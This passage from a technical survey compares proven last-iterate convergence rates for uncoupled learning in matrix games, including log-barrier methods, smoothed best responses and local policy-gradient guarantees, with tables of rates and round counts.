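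The other approach adds a penalty of strength τ for moving away from uniform play, and needs neither averages nor a shared number. After T rounds the strategies are within about 1/(τ√T) of the penalised game's equilibrium, which has a gap of order τ in the original game. The two errors balance when τ is about T^(−1/4), so the players must know T in advance. At an earlier round t, the guaranteed gap is T^(1/4)/t^(1/2). Ignoring constants, players who plan for 10⁸ rounds have no useful guarantee after 10,000 rounds, a gap of 0.1 after a million, and 0.01 at the end. Fiegel and colleagues also give a version that restarts with longer and longer horizons, but it mixes old and new strategies on a shared random schedule.

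A year later, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) removed all these limitations in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. Their penalty is the log-barrier, the sum of −ln x over the probabilities x of a player's actions, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. Playing a rare action produces a huge estimate, but with this penalty the update scales the estimate down by the action's small probability. With small enough steps, no probability more than doubles or falls by more than half in a round. Under the earlier entropy penalty, the corresponding limit on these changes holds only on average.

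The proof tracks U, roughly the square of the players' remaining incentive to move in the penalised game. With steps of order t^(−3/4) and a penalty of order t^(−1/4), the product of the two is 1/t, and in outline

Uₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/t)Uₜ + C·t^(−3/2),

where the last term comes from noise. So U falls like t^(−1/2) and the incentive to move like t^(−1/4), the same rate as the penalty. With high probability, the gap is of order t^(−1/4) in every round of the run, apart from a logarithmic factor. The players share nothing and don't need to know T.

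| Method | What the players see | Rate | Type of guarantee | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty, 2023 | Own rewards | T^(−1/8) | High probability | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| The same with other settings | Own rewards | T^(−1/6) | Average over runs | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| Playing the average, 2025 | Own rewards | T^(−1/5) | High probability | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
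| Explore or exploit, 2025 | Own rewards and a shared random number | T^(−1/3) | Average over runs | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| Entropy penalty with known T, 2025 | Own rewards | T^(−1/4) | Root mean square, near round T | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Log-barrier, 2026 | Own rewards | T^(−1/4) | High probability | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Estimated game with log-barrier, 2026 | Own rewards and opponent's actions | T^(−1/2) | High probability | 10² | 10⁴ |

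These counts ignore constants and logarithmic factors, which are large. For a two-by-two game, the proven bound for the 2025 method with known T is about 7·T^(−1/4), so it takes about 25 million rounds to fall to 0.1 and 250 billion to fall to 0.01. The bounds for the two methods with a shared random number need more than 10¹³ rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.1, partly because the proofs are deliberately loose. Fiegel and colleagues do not compute the constants for the log-barrier method, but they expect them to be high in theory and reasonable in practice.

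### Seeing a little more

If players also see each other's actions, they can estimate the whole payoff matrix, but this doesn't guarantee last-iterate convergence at the T^(−1/2) rate. Suppose both players mix a small amount p of uniform exploration into the equilibrium of the estimated game. A cell that the equilibrium doesn't use is played in about p² of all rounds, so after T rounds the error in its estimate is about 1/(p√T). The exploration adds a gap of about p. The best choice is p = T^(−1/4), which leaves a total gap of about T^(−1/4), no better than the rate without seeing actions.

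The players also cannot simply drop the actions that look bad. This table gives the row player's losses in an example with a small unknown ε.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

If both players choose action 3, the gap is 2ε. They can learn ε only if one plays 2 while the other plays 3, and then the gap is more than 1. A player choosing among slot machines never faces this problem, because playing a machine reveals how good it is.

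The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* divides play into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, each player estimates the payoff matrix from the previous epoch's data, adds a log-barrier for both players, and plays its part of the resulting equilibrium until the epoch ends. The barrier gives worse actions smaller probabilities, but never zero. It also prevents an action's probability from rising too sharply between epochs, so the players have enough data on the actions they are about to use. With high probability, the gap in every round t is of order d²/√t for d actions per player, ignoring logarithms. The factor d² is probably not the best possible.

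The paper also compares this algorithm with five others on two security games, one with 61 by 21 actions and the other with 39 by 35. Each algorithm ran ten times per game, for 10 million rounds. The new algorithm had the smallest gaps, and most of the methods converged at about the rates theory predicts. This suggests that, at least in these two games, the exponents are informative well before the proven bounds become useful.

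In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the feedback in another way. Their players choose points from convex sets, such as a range of prices or a division of resources, and see the exact payoff of the two chosen points. In a matrix game, players would see the expected payoff of their two mixed strategies instead of the reward from one draw of actions. For example, a player in matching pennies who shows heads half the time would see 0 rather than 1 or −1.

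Maiti and colleagues also have each player keep a running average of a background algorithm's proposals. In each phase, the player plays this average in about half the rounds and moves slightly from it towards a test point in the rest. The difference in payoff, divided by the size of the move, measures how good the test point is. Because the payoffs contain so little noise, phase t needs only about t³ rounds, which gives a rate of T^(−1/4) with high probability. The log-barrier method has the same rate, but Maiti and colleagues stress that results for the two kinds of feedback are not directly comparable.

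They also warn that some convergence results "in expectation" concern only the average strategy across runs. If half of all runs of matching pennies ended with both players always showing heads, and the other half with both always showing tails, the average strategies would be in equilibrium even though every run had the largest possible gap.

### Smoothed best responses and their bias

Other finite-time guarantees cover rules closer to ordinary Q-learning. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies players who keep the same value estimates as Q-learners but move their strategies only a small fraction of the way towards the softmax of those estimates in each round. The strategies then change much more slowly than the estimates, so the estimates have time to adjust to the opponent's current strategy.

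In zero-sum matrix games, this rule's distance from a quantal response equilibrium shrinks like 1/T. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which rules out such a fast rate only for Nash equilibrium. The gap to Nash equilibrium can be larger by up to 2τ ln m, where τ is the softmax temperature and m is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. Chen and colleagues call this difference the smoothing bias, and playing more rounds at a fixed temperature doesn't remove it.

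Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes some actions extremely rare. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof guarantees only that each action has probability at least 1/((m−1)e^(2/τ) + 1). The follow-up, *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives explicit constants, from which we can calculate the effect of lowering the temperature in a two-by-two game.

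| τ | Largest possible bias | Guaranteed probability of each action | Rounds until the bound on the remaining error is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.12 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.018 | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁶¹ |

The bound is probably very loose, but it shows why a rate of 1/T "up to a smoothing bias" is not a practical guarantee for Nash equilibrium. With added exploration, Chen and colleagues obtain a true ε-equilibrium in about ε^(−8) rounds, a rate of T^(−1/8). Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, prove a polynomial bound for a similar rule without extra exploration. Smoothed best responses therefore do not inherently require exponentially many rounds, but these more natural rules still have slower proven rates than the log-barrier method.

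### Local guarantees in general-sum games

All the guarantees so far in this section are for zero-sum games. In *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) proved convergence in general-sum games for players who start close to a suitable equilibrium. Each player plays an episode with its current strategy, estimates from its own rewards how a small change in strategy would affect its payoff, and adjusts its strategy in the direction it estimates will raise that payoff. The games can have several states, and a repeated matrix game is the special case with one state and one round per episode.

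The strongest result is for strict equilibria, in which every player uses a pure strategy and would do worse by switching to any other. If play starts close enough to such an equilibrium and the step sizes are suitable, it converges to the equilibrium with high probability, and a small change to the algorithm makes it reach the equilibrium exactly after finitely many episodes.

The coordination game with payoffs of 10 shows why this is possible. When both players choose A with probability 0.9, A earns 8 more than B on average, and at 0.99 it earns 9.8 more. The incentive to move towards the equilibrium doesn't shrink as the players approach it, so their strategies can reach the edge of the strategy set and stay there.

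Giannou and colleagues also prove a slower rate under a weaker condition, which requires a pull back towards the equilibrium from every nearby point. The squared distance to equilibrium then shrinks like 1/√n after n episodes. In a one-state matrix game, this result covers no equilibria beyond the strict ones. A player who randomises in equilibrium earns the same from each action it uses, so nothing pulls it back if it alone shifts probability between those actions. The local guarantees therefore don't cover matching pennies or Shapley's game, whose only equilibria are mixed.

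Even when a strict equilibrium exists, players who don't know the payoffs can't tell whether they have started close enough to it for the local theorems to apply. By Hart and Mansour's communication bound, uncoupled players may need a number of rounds exponential in the number of players to find a pure equilibrium, and most of those rounds may pass before they get that close.
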